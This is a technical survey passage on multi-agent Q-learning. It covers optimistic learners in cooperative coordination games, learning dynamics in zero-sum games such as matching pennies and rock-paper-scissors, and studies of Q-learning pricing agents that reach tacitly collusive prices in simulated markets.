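Ordinary deep Q-networks failed to coordinate in many runs, even on the original layout. The best hysteretic and lenient agents performed equally well, but the hysteretic ones took fewer steps over all of training and needed no temperatures. Leniency therefore offered no advantage when rewards were deterministic.

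Palmer and colleagues then offered a choice of two drop zones. One always paid 0.8, while the other paid 1 on 60% of deliveries and 0.4 on the rest, for an average of 0.76. Hysteretic agents with a ratio of 0.7 settled on the better zone in 42.5% of 40 runs. This is probably because, under the fixed-point equation, their estimate for the random zone settles at 0.81, just above the 0.8 of the certain one. Agents would need a ratio above 0.75 to rank the zones correctly, but those with ratios above 0.7 frequently failed to coordinate at all.

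A "scheduled" hysteretic network largely avoids this conflict by using a ratio of 0.9 at the end of an episode and lower ratios, down to 0.4, for earlier steps. At 0.9, the estimated value of the random zone settles at about 0.78, below that of the certain one. The schedule raised the success rate to 77.5%. Lenient agents reached 75% with ordinary exploration. They reached 100% when they also explored more in states with high temperatures, but only with the best settings found.

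#### A less favourable retest

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2023), in *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models*, also tested agents on the choice between these two zones. Scheduled hysteretic networks delivered to the better zone in 10% of episodes, lenient networks in 33% and ordinary networks in 21%. These figures are not directly comparable with Palmer and colleagues' results, because Nguyen and colleagues trained for 1,000 episodes instead of 5,000 and counted every episode, including the earliest. With Palmer and colleagues' standard settings, lenient agents may still ignore up to half of their bad surprises after 1,000 episodes.

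The differences within the retest are harder to dismiss. The best method had no optimistic updates and was based on a model of human memory that gives more weight to recent and frequent outcomes. It chose the better zone in 80% of episodes. That figure fell to 16% when Nguyen and colleagues added hysteresis with a ratio of 0.02, and to 29% when they added leniency.

The networks did no worse when the lucky reward was larger but rarer. When the inferior zone gave a reward of 7 on a tenth of deliveries and 0.06 otherwise, hysteretic networks chose the better zone in 82% of episodes, lenient networks in 74% and ordinary networks in 81%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the choice became easier because the agents seldom saw the high reward.

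### Separating mistakes from chance

Hysteretic and lenient networks both reduce the effect of worse-than-expected outcomes without identifying their cause. Later methods tried to recognise a teammate's mistake from the size or pattern of rewards.

#### Discarding failed episodes

*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also by Palmer's group, turns the climbing game into a longer task with about 16 million state-action pairs. Two firefighters each collect an explosive, an extinguisher or a fire blanket, corresponding to high, middle and low in the climbing game, then meet at a fire. The reward is 0.8 for two explosives, 0.6 for two extinguishers, 0.4 for two blankets and −1 for an explosive and an extinguisher. In the partly random version, two extinguishers earn either 1 or 0, averaging 0.6.

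Coordination was easier when the firefighters could watch each other choose. In some trained pairs, one agent waited to see what the other took. When they chose in separate rooms, hysteretic agents with a ratio of 0.9 tended to choose the blankets, even without random rewards. With a ratio of 0.5, they chose the explosives when rewards were certain, but some did not when rewards were random. Lenient agents coped with partly random rewards but struggled with fully random ones. They also had limited success when ten civilians wandered around and blocked the way.

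The new method keeps a range of acceptable total rewards for each item. The top of the range is the best reward so far. The bottom starts at the same value and falls slowly, only after episodes whose reward is close to the best. The agent discards an episode if its reward is below this range or unusually low compared with recent rewards for the same item. An episode with a clash, which gives a reward of −1, therefore doesn't enter the replay memory. Unlike a lenient learner, the agent keeps discarding such episodes late in training.

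Most runs reached the explosives, with both certain and random rewards. With partly random rewards, the agents first moved towards the extinguishers and then corrected themselves. However, the method relies on clashes bringing lower rewards than bad luck does. If a teammate's mistake and an unlucky draw both bring 0, the agent cannot tell them apart from the reward alone. The agent also needs a label for each episode's outcome, such as which item it picked up. Lyu and Amato consider the method unsuitable for general use because many tasks provide no such label.

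#### Comparing results with a predicted range

Lyu and Amato's own method learns a distribution of future rewards instead of a single average. The network estimates quantiles, such as the values that the total reward has a 10% or 90% chance of falling below. After each step, the agent calculates how likely the new estimate of future rewards is under its earlier prediction. When the new estimate is lower than predicted, the agent multiplies its learning rate by this likelihood, or by a fixed ratio β if that is larger. If an action's rewards have varied widely, another low reward is unsurprising and the agent learns from it at almost the full rate. A result far below the predicted range has less effect, since it may come from a teammate's exploration.

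To check this, Lyu and Amato recorded the likelihoods in a task where four agents had to reach a target together. While the agents were improving, an agent's likelihoods were much lower when only its teammates were exploring than when it was exploring itself, even though the agents had no information about who was exploring. But because the distinction is statistical, a mistake that a teammate makes often enough becomes part of the predicted range, and the agent then treats it as chance.

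On a 4 × 4 grid with four agents, lenient networks still failed in about half of the episodes, while the new method's failure rate fell to zero. With five agents, the new method learned an effective policy, though with noisy results, and the lenient networks did not. Lyu and Amato tuned the lenient network's many settings only one at a time, so better settings might narrow the gap. Learning distributions also accounts for some of the improvement by itself, since a quantile network with ordinary hysteresis already did better than Omidshafiei and colleagues' network in two-agent tests.

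Lyu and Amato also tried applying optimism only to the choice of actions, leaving the learning rates unchanged. The agents at first chose actions using the upper part of the predicted distribution, then gradually shifted to using the whole distribution as exploration decreased. This sped up learning in a task where 30% of moves did not go as intended, both with and without the likelihood rule.

### Optimism in recent work

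Zhang and colleagues, who connected optimism to risk-seeking in 2025, call most earlier optimistic methods heuristic because they lack a theoretical basis. Their rule for adjusting a policy weights each action by e^(λA), where A is the action's advantage over the policy's value in that state and λ is again how risk-seeking the learner is. This weight rises smoothly as A increases, whereas hysteretic learning changes its learning rate abruptly when a result is worse than expected.

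Another line of work uses optimism in exploration, not in the value estimates. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute some coordination failures to agents trying the best joint action too rarely. In one of their examples, two agents receive 8 if both pick a particular action, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise. QMIX, a common method that trains the team centrally, estimated the value of the best joint action at −7.76 rather than 8. A network learns mostly from what the agents do often, so a good joint action that they rarely try has little influence on its estimates.

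Their remedy is to train separate optimistic networks whose estimates can only rise. The agents use these networks only for exploratory moves and otherwise rely on ordinary values. This makes them try promising combinations more often, so the ordinary values are trained on more good examples. In matrix games, a pursuit task and StarCraft battles, the method learned faster and achieved higher rewards or win rates than the standard methods. A lucky reward can still lead agents to explore the wrong action, but it doesn't permanently inflate the values they normally use to choose. The tests all used centralised training, so they don't show whether separate optimistic networks would work for agents that learn alone.

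## Matching pennies: Q-learners with opposed interests

The agents so far were teammates, so they all had a reason to keep a joint action that worked well. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the losing player has a reason to change its action. The simplest example is matching pennies. Players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ.

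No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the loser could have won by switching. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probabilities. Each then earns 0 on average whatever it does, so neither can gain by changing. An agent that always takes its highest-valued action can play this way only by breaking exact ties at random.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose that both players are ordinary Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.5 and no exploration, and that both start with a slight preference for heads. The table shows each player's values for heads and tails before each round:

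| Round | A's values | B's values | A shows | B shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20, 0 | 0.20, 0 | heads | heads | A |
| 2 | 0.60, 0 | −0.40, 0 | heads | tails | B |
| 3 | −0.20, 0 | −0.40, 0.50 | tails | tails | A |
| 4 | −0.20, 0.50 | −0.40, −0.25 | tails | tails | A |
| 5 | −0.20, 0.75 | −0.40, −0.63 | tails | heads | B |
| 6 | −0.20, −0.13 | 0.30, −0.63 | tails | heads | B |
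| 7 | −0.20, −0.56 | 0.65, −0.63 | heads | heads | A |

B loses the first round, so its value for heads drops below its value for tails and it switches. A then loses and follows B to tails. B loses twice more and goes back to heads, and A follows again after losing twice. By round 7 both players are showing heads, as they did at the start.

Two Q-learners playing matching pennies never stop switching choices. Whichever pair of choices they reach, one player loses every round, and its Q-value for its current choice falls towards −1. Its Q-value for the other choice is above −1, so it eventually switches. A smaller learning rate makes each stage longer but does not end the cycle.

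Each player wins three of the first six rounds, so their average rewards equal the equilibrium reward of 0. Their behaviour is still far from the equilibrium, because an opponent who knew the pattern could win every round.

### Minimax-Q: a small game in each state

Littman designed minimax-Q for games in which the best policy is random. It keeps a value Q(s, a, o) for each combination of the agent's own action a and the opponent's action o. After each step it makes the correction

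Q(s, a, o) ← Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a, o) ]

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

where π is a set of probabilities for the agent's own actions. Ordinary Q-learning values the next state by its best single action. Minimax-Q values it by the highest average reward that the agent can guarantee against any opponent.

A lopsided version of matching pennies shows the calculation. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, use a game with these payoffs for A:

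| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | 2 | −2 |
| **A shows tails** | 0 | 2 |

Always showing heads guarantees A only −2, and always showing tails guarantees 0. If A shows heads with probability p, it earns 2p on average when B shows heads and 2 − 4p when B shows tails. These are equal at p = 1/3, so A then averages 2/3 whatever B does.

Minimax-Q has to solve a problem like this for each state it updates. The agent must also see its opponent's actions to know which entry to correct, and it must know that the game is zero-sum, so it is not an independent learner. It also earns less than it could against weak opponents. If B always showed tails, A could earn 2 per round by doing the same, but minimax-Q would keep its mixture and earn 2/3. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that the original experiments showed advantages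 over standard Q-learning.

### WoLF-PHC: slow when winning, fast when losing

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, proposed a method that learns a random policy without observing the opponent. Its name, WoLF-PHC, stands for "Win or Learn Fast policy hill climbing". The agent keeps ordinary Q-values for its own actions, but also stores its current policy π and the average π̄ of its past policies. After each step in state s, it does the following:

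1. It updates Q(s, a) for the action it took, as in ordinary Q-learning.
2. It adds 1 to C(s), the number of visits to the state, and moves the average policy towards the current one: π̄(s, b) ← π̄(s, b) + [π(s, b) − π̄(s, b)] / C(s), for every action b.
3. It compares Σ π(s, b) Q(s, b) with Σ π̄(s, b) Q(s, b). If the current policy has the higher value, the agent counts itself as winning and uses a small step δ_w. Otherwise it uses a larger step δ_l.
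4. It takes δ/(n − 1) of probability from each action except the highest-valued one, or all that the action has left if that is less, and gives the total to the highest-valued action. Here n is the number of actions.

Suppose A's average policy in matching pennies is to show heads half the time, and its current policy is to show heads 70% of the time. If its values are 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails, the current policy is worth 0.08 and the average policy is worth 0. A is winning, so with δ_w = 0.03 it raises the probability of heads to 73%. If the two values were reversed, A would be losing, and with δ_l = 0.06 it would lower the probability to 64%.

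To see why this helps, let p and q be the probabilities that A and B show heads. A's average reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so if q is above one half, A earns more by raising p. If p is also above one half, A is winning, and raising p moves it further from the equilibrium, so A raises it slowly. If p is below one half, A is losing, and raising p moves it back towards the equilibrium, so A raises it quickly. The agent uses the average policy in place of the equilibrium policy, which isn't available to it.

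The effect can be calculated for an idealised case in which steps are tiny, both players know exactly when they are winning, and each changes its policy in proportion to the possible gain. If the two step sizes are equal, p and q circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. If δ_l is twice δ_w, each full circle reduces that distance to a quarter of its previous value.

*Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate* recounts an earlier proof by Singh, Kearns and Mansour that average payoffs converge for learners with a single step size, even though their strategies may keep changing. Bowling and Veloso proved that varying the step size makes the strategies converge too, in a restricted class of repeated matrix games. Their evidence for more general stochastic games was experimental.

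### Boltzmann Q-learning: exploring for good

Boltzmann Q-learners also choose at random at any temperature T above zero. Researchers often study them in an idealised form, in which the agents play many rounds between small changes of policy. The probability x(a) of an action then changes at the rate

x(a) × [ r(a) − r̄ − T ( ln x(a) − Σ x(b) ln x(b) ) ]

where r(a) is the action's average reward against the opponent's current policy, and r̄ is the agent's average reward over all its actions. The reward terms make better-than-average actions more common. The temperature term makes rare actions more common and common ones rarer.

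The policies stop changing when each agent's probabilities match the Boltzmann formula for the rewards it is getting. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium, a noisy version of a Nash equilibrium in which better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur. In the lopsided game, B's rewards are −2 times A's. Solving the formula for both players at T = 1 shows that A plays heads 32% of the time and B plays heads 54% of the time. At T = 0.1 the figures are 33% and 65%, close to the Nash equilibrium of one third and two thirds.

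Leonardos and colleagues proved that the idealised learners converge exponentially fast to a single noisy equilibrium in zero-sum games, provided that every agent has a positive temperature. The result also covers networks of players who each play two-player games with their neighbours, if the rewards across the network balance out. The proof tracks the distance between the current policies and the equilibrium, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the reward terms cancel and exploration alone determines how the distance changes, so it shrinks at a rate proportional to the temperatures.

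If all the temperatures are zero, the distance stays constant. In simulations of the lopsided game without exploration, the policies cycled around the Nash equilibrium. Exploration by one of the two players was enough to stop the cycling. In a network of seven players, however, exploration by three of them did not lead all the others to a unique outcome.

A designer who wants the Nash equilibrium itself can lower the temperatures slowly, so that the policies follow the noisy equilibrium as it moves. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* shows that, even outside zero-sum games, any amount of exploration makes the policies settle when there are two players with two actions each, though generally not at a Nash equilibrium.

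#### Chaos in rock, paper, scissors

With three actions, learners that don't explore can do worse than cycle. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) studies rock-paper-scissors with a reward for ties. The game stays zero-sum if one player gains from a tie exactly what the other loses. The learners add up past rewards and may gradually forget old ones. Forgetting has the same effect on the policies as a positive temperature, and perfect memory corresponds to a temperature of zero.

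With perfect memory and no reward for ties, the policies follow regular loops that never quite repeat. When a tie gives one player 0.5 and the other −0.5, the policies' motion can become chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting policies grow until long-run prediction is impossible. Some starting policies in the same game still lead to regular loops.

*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* points out that in this zero-sum case, even when learning is chaotic, play keeps returning close to where it began, and each agent's average reward over time reaches its optimal value. At any given moment, though, an agent's current policy may be poor.

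Sato and Crutchfield also found stable cycles and chaos in learners that forget, but their examples are not zero-sum. In one chaotic case, a tie gave one player a reward of 0.5 and the other −0.365. These results are consistent with the convergence proof, which requires the rewards to balance.

Learning is less stable in real play, which proceeds in separate rounds, than in the idealised equations. In simulations of rock, paper, scissors without forgetting, *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (2009) found that the policies drifted outwards from their loops, towards choosing only some of the actions. Adding players also makes learning less stable. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, analysed randomly generated games that had many possible actions and were not necessarily zero-sum. The range of settings in which learning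 converges to a stable point shrank to nothing as the number of players grew.

Different learning speeds can also stop the cycling. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes work by Leslie and Collins in which independent Q-learners with different learning rates converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The faster learner can treat its opponent as almost fixed, but the players need some way to decide which of them will learn faster.

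### What is proved for games with several states

In a Markov game, the value of an action depends partly on how both players will act in later states. The payoffs that a learner faces in one state therefore change as the players learn in the others. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, dealt with this by making each agent learn at two speeds. The agent keeps a value q(s, a) for each of its own actions and a separate value v(s) for each state:

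q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + min(1, α/π(a)) × [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ]

v(s) ← v(s) + η [ Σ π(b) q(s, b) − v(s) ]

π contains the agent's Boltzmann probabilities in state s. Both rates shrink as the agent revisits the state, but η shrinks faster than α. Because the state values change slowly, the payoffs in each state stay nearly fixed long enough for the players to learn how to play there. The agent corrects rare actions less often, and dividing α by π(a) compensates for this. An action with probability 0.1 gets a tenth of the corrections, but each is ten times as large.

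Neither player sees the other's actions or rewards, and neither has to know that the game is zero-sum or even that it has an opponent. It only needs to know a bound on the size of the rewards. Sayin and colleagues proved convergence in two cases:

- If the temperature falls to a small positive level, the state values end up close to their equilibrium values. It must be possible to get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.
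- If the temperature falls to zero slowly enough, the state values converge exactly. In this case, the players must have some chance of reaching every state within a fixed number of steps, whatever they do.

The conditions on states matter because if the game gets stuck in one state, the players can no longer correct their values for the others. The proof also relies on a property of zero-sum games. If the estimated values of the next states are wrong by at most e, the equilibrium value calculated for the current state is wrong by at most γe, so repeated updates shrink the error.

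This guarantee covers a weighted average of each player's past policies, not the player's current policy, and it gives no rate of convergence. In their simulations, Sayin and colleagues used α = 1/c^0.9 and η = 1/c after c visits to a state. The two rates separate very slowly, with α only twice η after 1,000 visits and four times η after a million. *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) still described the time the method needs as completely unknown.

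#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, added a stored policy that changes more slowly than the action values but faster than the state values. At each step the policy moves a little towards the action with the highest value, with some exploration mixed in. The guarantee covers the policies the agents actually play, and the same algorithm also has a guarantee for team games. The zero-sum proof is a sketch that builds on earlier work. It assumes that any state can follow any other in a single step, whatever the players do.

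The result is an approximate equilibrium, in which a player could gain at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward by changing its policy, where ε is the exploration rate. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 20. The returns of any two policies differ by at most 20, so the guarantee rules nothing out at this exploration rate. At ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.2.

Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proved that the players' current policies converge and bounded how quickly they do so. The bound is on the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could each gain by changing their policy alone, in the worst starting state. With high probability, in every round t, the gap is at most proportional to t^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds. The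 best earlier guarantee of this kind, by Cai and colleagues in 2023, had an exponent slightly weaker than −1/9, so halving that bound took more than 500 times as many rounds.

The algorithm, which is not a form of Q-learning, has each player store a policy and a value for each state. The player holds the values fixed until the game has visited every state at least once. Meanwhile, it adjusts its policy from its own rewards, with a penalty that stops any action's probability from getting too close to zero. It then changes the state values by a small, limited amount. Zhang assumes that the expected time to get from any state to any other has an upper limit, whatever policies the players use. The players don't need to know this limit, but each needs to know how many actions its opponent has.

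Seeing the opponent's actions speeds up learning, at least in games with one state. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) achieves a rate of t^(−1/2), so halving the gap takes only four times as many rounds. A later paper, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026), also achieves the best possible dependence on the number of actions, again up to logarithmic factors.

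*Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) studies the opposite situation, in which the learner sees its opponent's actions but never its own rewards. The game must be symmetric, meaning that swapping the players' policies swaps their rewards. The aim is for the learner's average reward to approach at least 0, the fair result in such a game.

### Why the methods do not transfer

Optimism helps a learner when the other agent's improvement raises its rewards, but an opponent's improvement lowers them. Suppose that A can either play matching pennies or pass for a certain reward of 0.5. If B chooses heads or tails at random, playing gives A 1 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 0. By the fixed-point rule for hysteretic Q-learning, a learner with a ratio of 0.1 values playing at 0.82, because 1 − 0.82 is a tenth of 0.82 + 1, so it plays instead of taking the certain 0.5.

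B can exploit this. By the same calculation, A will prefer playing to passing as long as it wins more than 23% of the rounds. At a 23% win rate, A loses an average of 0.54 per round. An ordinary Q-learner would play only if it won more than 75% of the rounds.

Full optimism is even worse. Once a Distributed Q-learner has won with both heads and tails, it permanently values both at 1. Its tie-breaking rule then keeps it on its current choice, and any opponent that learns this can beat it whenever it doesn't explore.

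WoLF-PHC has the reverse problem. It changes its policy fastest when it is doing badly, which helps against an opponent but not with a teammate that is still exploring. Matignon and colleagues found that it never reached the best joint action in the climbing game. It also failed in every trial of the penalty game with k = −100, but succeeded in every trial when there was no penalty.

Their settings made success in the climbing game nearly impossible. With steps of at most 0.0001 over 3,000 rounds, an action's probability could rise from one third to no more than 63%. The safe action, low, would still have been the best reply to a partner that had moved as far as it could towards low. With larger steps, the pair would probably have moved from a reward of 5 to one of 7, but WoLF-PHC has no mechanism for giving less weight to the penalties incurred while learning to reach 11.

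It did better in the pursuit tasks. With two predators, it caught the prey about as often as hysteretic Q-learning. With four, it had the best average of the methods tested. Three of its five runs reached about 100 captures per 1,000 steps, but the other two still had no captures after 10,000 trials.

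## Two sellers setting prices: Q-learners that coordinate against buyers

Two competing sellers each gain by taking customers from the other, but both earn more if both keep their prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers keep prices high without an agreement or any communication. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that independent Q-learners can arrive at such prices by trial and error. Other researchers have since reproduced the high prices, but they disagree about what the agents have learned.

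### The simulated market

Each of two sellers offers one product, which costs 1 per unit to supply. A buyer can choose either product or buy nothing. Lower prices attract more buyers, but the products differ, so some people still choose the dearer one. A seller that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells to this share of buyers:

e^((2 − p)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − p′)/0.25) + 1 ]

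The 1 stands for buying nothing. The seller's reward is this share multiplied by its margin, p − 1.

In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge about 1.47, the competitive price. The monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit, is about 1.93. By the formula, each seller earns 0.223 per round at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. But each can gain by undercutting the other. If one seller cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66 while the other does not, it earns 0.412 and its rival earns 0.200.

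Repeating the game can remove the temptation to undercut. Suppose the rival would respond to a price cut by permanently charging the competitive price. The seller who cuts then gains an extra 0.07 once but loses 0.11 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, those losses are worth about 2.2 today. High prices can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as the sellers remember past prices and care enough about the future.

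Calvano and colleagues' agents chose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The state consisted of both prices from the previous round, which gave 225 states and a table of 3,375 Q-values per agent. In the main experiment, the learning rate was 0.15 and the agents used ε-greedy exploration, with

ε = e^(−0.000004t)

in round t. An agent thus still acted at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. Training ended when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Depending on the amount of exploration, this took from about 400,000 rounds to several million.

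To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% at the competitive level and 100% at the monopoly level. Over 1,000 sessions it averaged 85%, which is a profit of about 0.32 per seller per round. It stayed between 70% and 90% across the learning rates and exploration decay speeds tested. Both agents settled on the same price in 28% of sessions and on two different prices in 37%. In the rest, prices repeated in a cycle, usually of two rounds.

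At 1.78, a common final price, buyers pay 21% more than at the competitive price, and the share who buy anything falls from 94% to 83%. In the climbing game, failing to coordinate hurt only the learners themselves, but here the learners' successful coordination hurts buyers, whose losses do not enter either agent's reward.

Prices were much closer to competitive levels when retaliation could not matter. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the gaps between the available prices. Agents with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains.

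### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues then forced one trained agent to undercut its rival for a single round and let both follow their learned policies afterwards. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Undercutting reduced the agent's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases.

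After one agent was forced to cut its price slightly, both agents then charged even less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be odd if prices were just returning to a stable level, but makes sense as punishment. Like many economists, they count high prices as collusion only if rewards and punishments sustain them. Otherwise, the sellers may just have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

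### High prices without punishment

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, showed that such a failure can raise prices by itself. In their basic market, two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to supply. Buyers choose the cheaper product if its price is at most 10, and the sellers share the demand if their prices are equal. The agents have no memory, so they cannot punish each other, and a discount factor of 0, so the prospect of future punishment cannot affect their choices.

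Asker and colleagues varied only the update rule. Under asynchronous updating, as in ordinary Q-learning, an agent updates only the value of the price it charged. Under synchronous updating, it also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updates all the values. Over 100 runs, asynchronous agents ended at a median price of 8.34, while synchronous agents always ended at 2.13, an equilibrium price.

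The high prices survive because of outdated values. All values start between 10 and 20, more than any price can earn, so the agents try one price after another and lower their estimates. Suppose both happen to reach 8.34 together, where each earns 3.17. An agent that charged 8.24 instead would earn 6.24. But if its value for 8.24 started at 15 and it tried that price in 15 rounds when its rival charged less, the value is now below 3.17. The agent never tries 8.24 again, so it never corrects the error. A synchronous agent would raise the value at once.

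Even a little economic knowledge helps keep prices down. When Asker and colleagues gave the agents only the rule that a higher price cannot increase sales, no run ended with a price above 3.84. Random exploration was less effective, and the median price was still 4.15 with the most exploration they tested.

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied with an experiment that changed how the agents explored. In a similar market, with a cost of 1 and a maximum price of 2, they compared high starting values with random exploration from neutral starting values. Agents without memory ended well above cost with high starting values, but with random exploration they almost always ended at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Under random exploration, agents with memory also priced competitively when they put little weight on future profits, but earned more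 than 80% of monopoly profits when they put enough weight on them. They punished undercutting only in this last case.

The two groups' results for random exploration are less contradictory than they look, because Asker and colleagues added it to high starting values, whereas Calvano and colleagues used it alone. The finer price grid in Asker and colleagues' test does not explain the difference, because Calvano and colleagues also found nearly competitive prices with 100 price levels.

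Memory and foresight raise prices further. When Asker and colleagues gave synchronous agents a one-round memory and a discount factor of 0.95, the median price was 6.25, compared with an equilibrium price of at most 2.51 for a single round. Asynchronous agents reached the monopoly price of 10. However, this does not show that the synchronous agents learned to punish. Their update corrects the immediate profit from an untried price, but the value of the state that price would lead to may still be wrong.

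#### Linked estimates

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe another way memoryless learners can keep prices high, which they call spontaneous coupling. Suppose two sellers each earn 3 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. The agents optimise only for immediate rewards and seldom explore.

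While both agents charge the high price, each estimates its value at about 3. Occasional trials of the low price earn 4, so the estimate for the low price rises until one agent switches. The other then earns 0 from the high price and soon switches too. Both now earn 1 per round, and their estimates for the low price fall quickly because they use it in most rounds. Their estimates for the high price hardly change because they rarely try it, and still mostly reflect the period when both charged it. The high price soon has the higher estimate for both agents, and they return to it.

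The agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because each agent's reward depends on both prices. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if each agent updates the values of all its actions at the same speed, the cycle disappears and the agents learn to undercut each other.

This explains high prices among agents without memory, but Calvano and colleagues' original agents had memory, explored a great deal and started from neutral values. Determining whether those agents learned to punish requires a closer look at their policies.

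### Testing the punishment

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the original market for two million rounds each. Average prices were 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 87%. The response to a forced price cut also reappeared. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both agents later returned to their earlier prices.

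They then froze the policies and tried other disturbances. When they forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same reaction. Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that a strategy can punish any departure from the usual prices and still be collusive, although they found it puzzling that agents would learn to punish price increases.

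In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 states eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the return to high prices is not evidence of why the rival cut its price, since prices would return after any disturbance. But punishment is still possible, because a seller that punishes briefly and then forgives would also return from every state. Calvano and colleagues argue that agents have to learn to do so because exploration keeps disrupting their coordination.

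Checking whether an agent could profit from abandoning the high price is a more telling test. The single-round cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best plan against each partner's frozen policy, letting the agent keep adjusting its price. This plan raised discounted profits by an average of 17.5%. The partner's reaction therefore deters a simple undercut but not a well-planned one, and the agents stay at high prices partly because they never discover the better plan.

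Calvano and colleagues had reported a much smaller figure. In about half of their sessions, both agents were already playing a best response at the prices they had reached, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the 0.2% covers only one-step improvements, but Calvano and colleagues describe comparing each agent's policy with its best response to the rival's final policy, so the discrepancy is not fully resolved. Training accounts for some of it, since the best plan gained 10.4% in five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the original study.

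The agents learned behaviour specific to their training partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. By the demand formula, the lower price gives a profit gain of about 21%. Calvano and colleagues had measured a drop in profit gain from 85% to about 20% immediately after exchanging partners.

The agents also did badly against a scripted seller that charged a high price until undercut and the competitive price forever after. 77% of them undercut it within four rounds. This shows that they had learned one partner's habits and had no general rule for keeping prices high. Because the agents could no longer learn, it doesn't show that Q-learners are unable to respond to threats.

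### From the simulation to real markets

Training time is an obvious obstacle. In the middle of Calvano and colleagues' range of settings, agents needed an average of 850,000 rounds. That would take eight years if they changed prices every five minutes, although profits begin to rise much earlier. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) suggests one reason for the delay. A rival that sets prices at random does not punish undercutting, so an agent has no reason to keep its price high. The paper also finds that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster than Q-learning, though only in some runs.

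A company could train its agent in a simulator, but the agent would then face an unfamiliar rival. When Calvano and colleagues let their newly matched agents continue learning, profits recovered to somewhat below their original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. In a similar test by Asker and colleagues, the average price set by asynchronous agents fell from 9.08 in the simulator to about 4.7 against unfamiliar rivals, still well above the competitive level of at most 2.57.

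High prices also survived several changes to the market. Calvano and colleagues report these average profit gains:

| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two equal sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, with costs of 1 and 0.5 | 76% |
| Two sellers, with costs of 1 and 0.25 | 71% |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | less than 60% |
| Two equal sellers, 100 possible prices | 70% |

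Some of the decline occurs because the agents' tables grow but their exploration doesn't. With four sellers, each agent has more than 750,000 Q-values. When Calvano and colleagues increased exploration for three sellers, the profit gain rose to about 75%. Competition has a stronger effect when the agents have no memory or foresight. In Asker and colleagues' basic market, the median price was competitive with four or more sellers, even under asynchronous updating.

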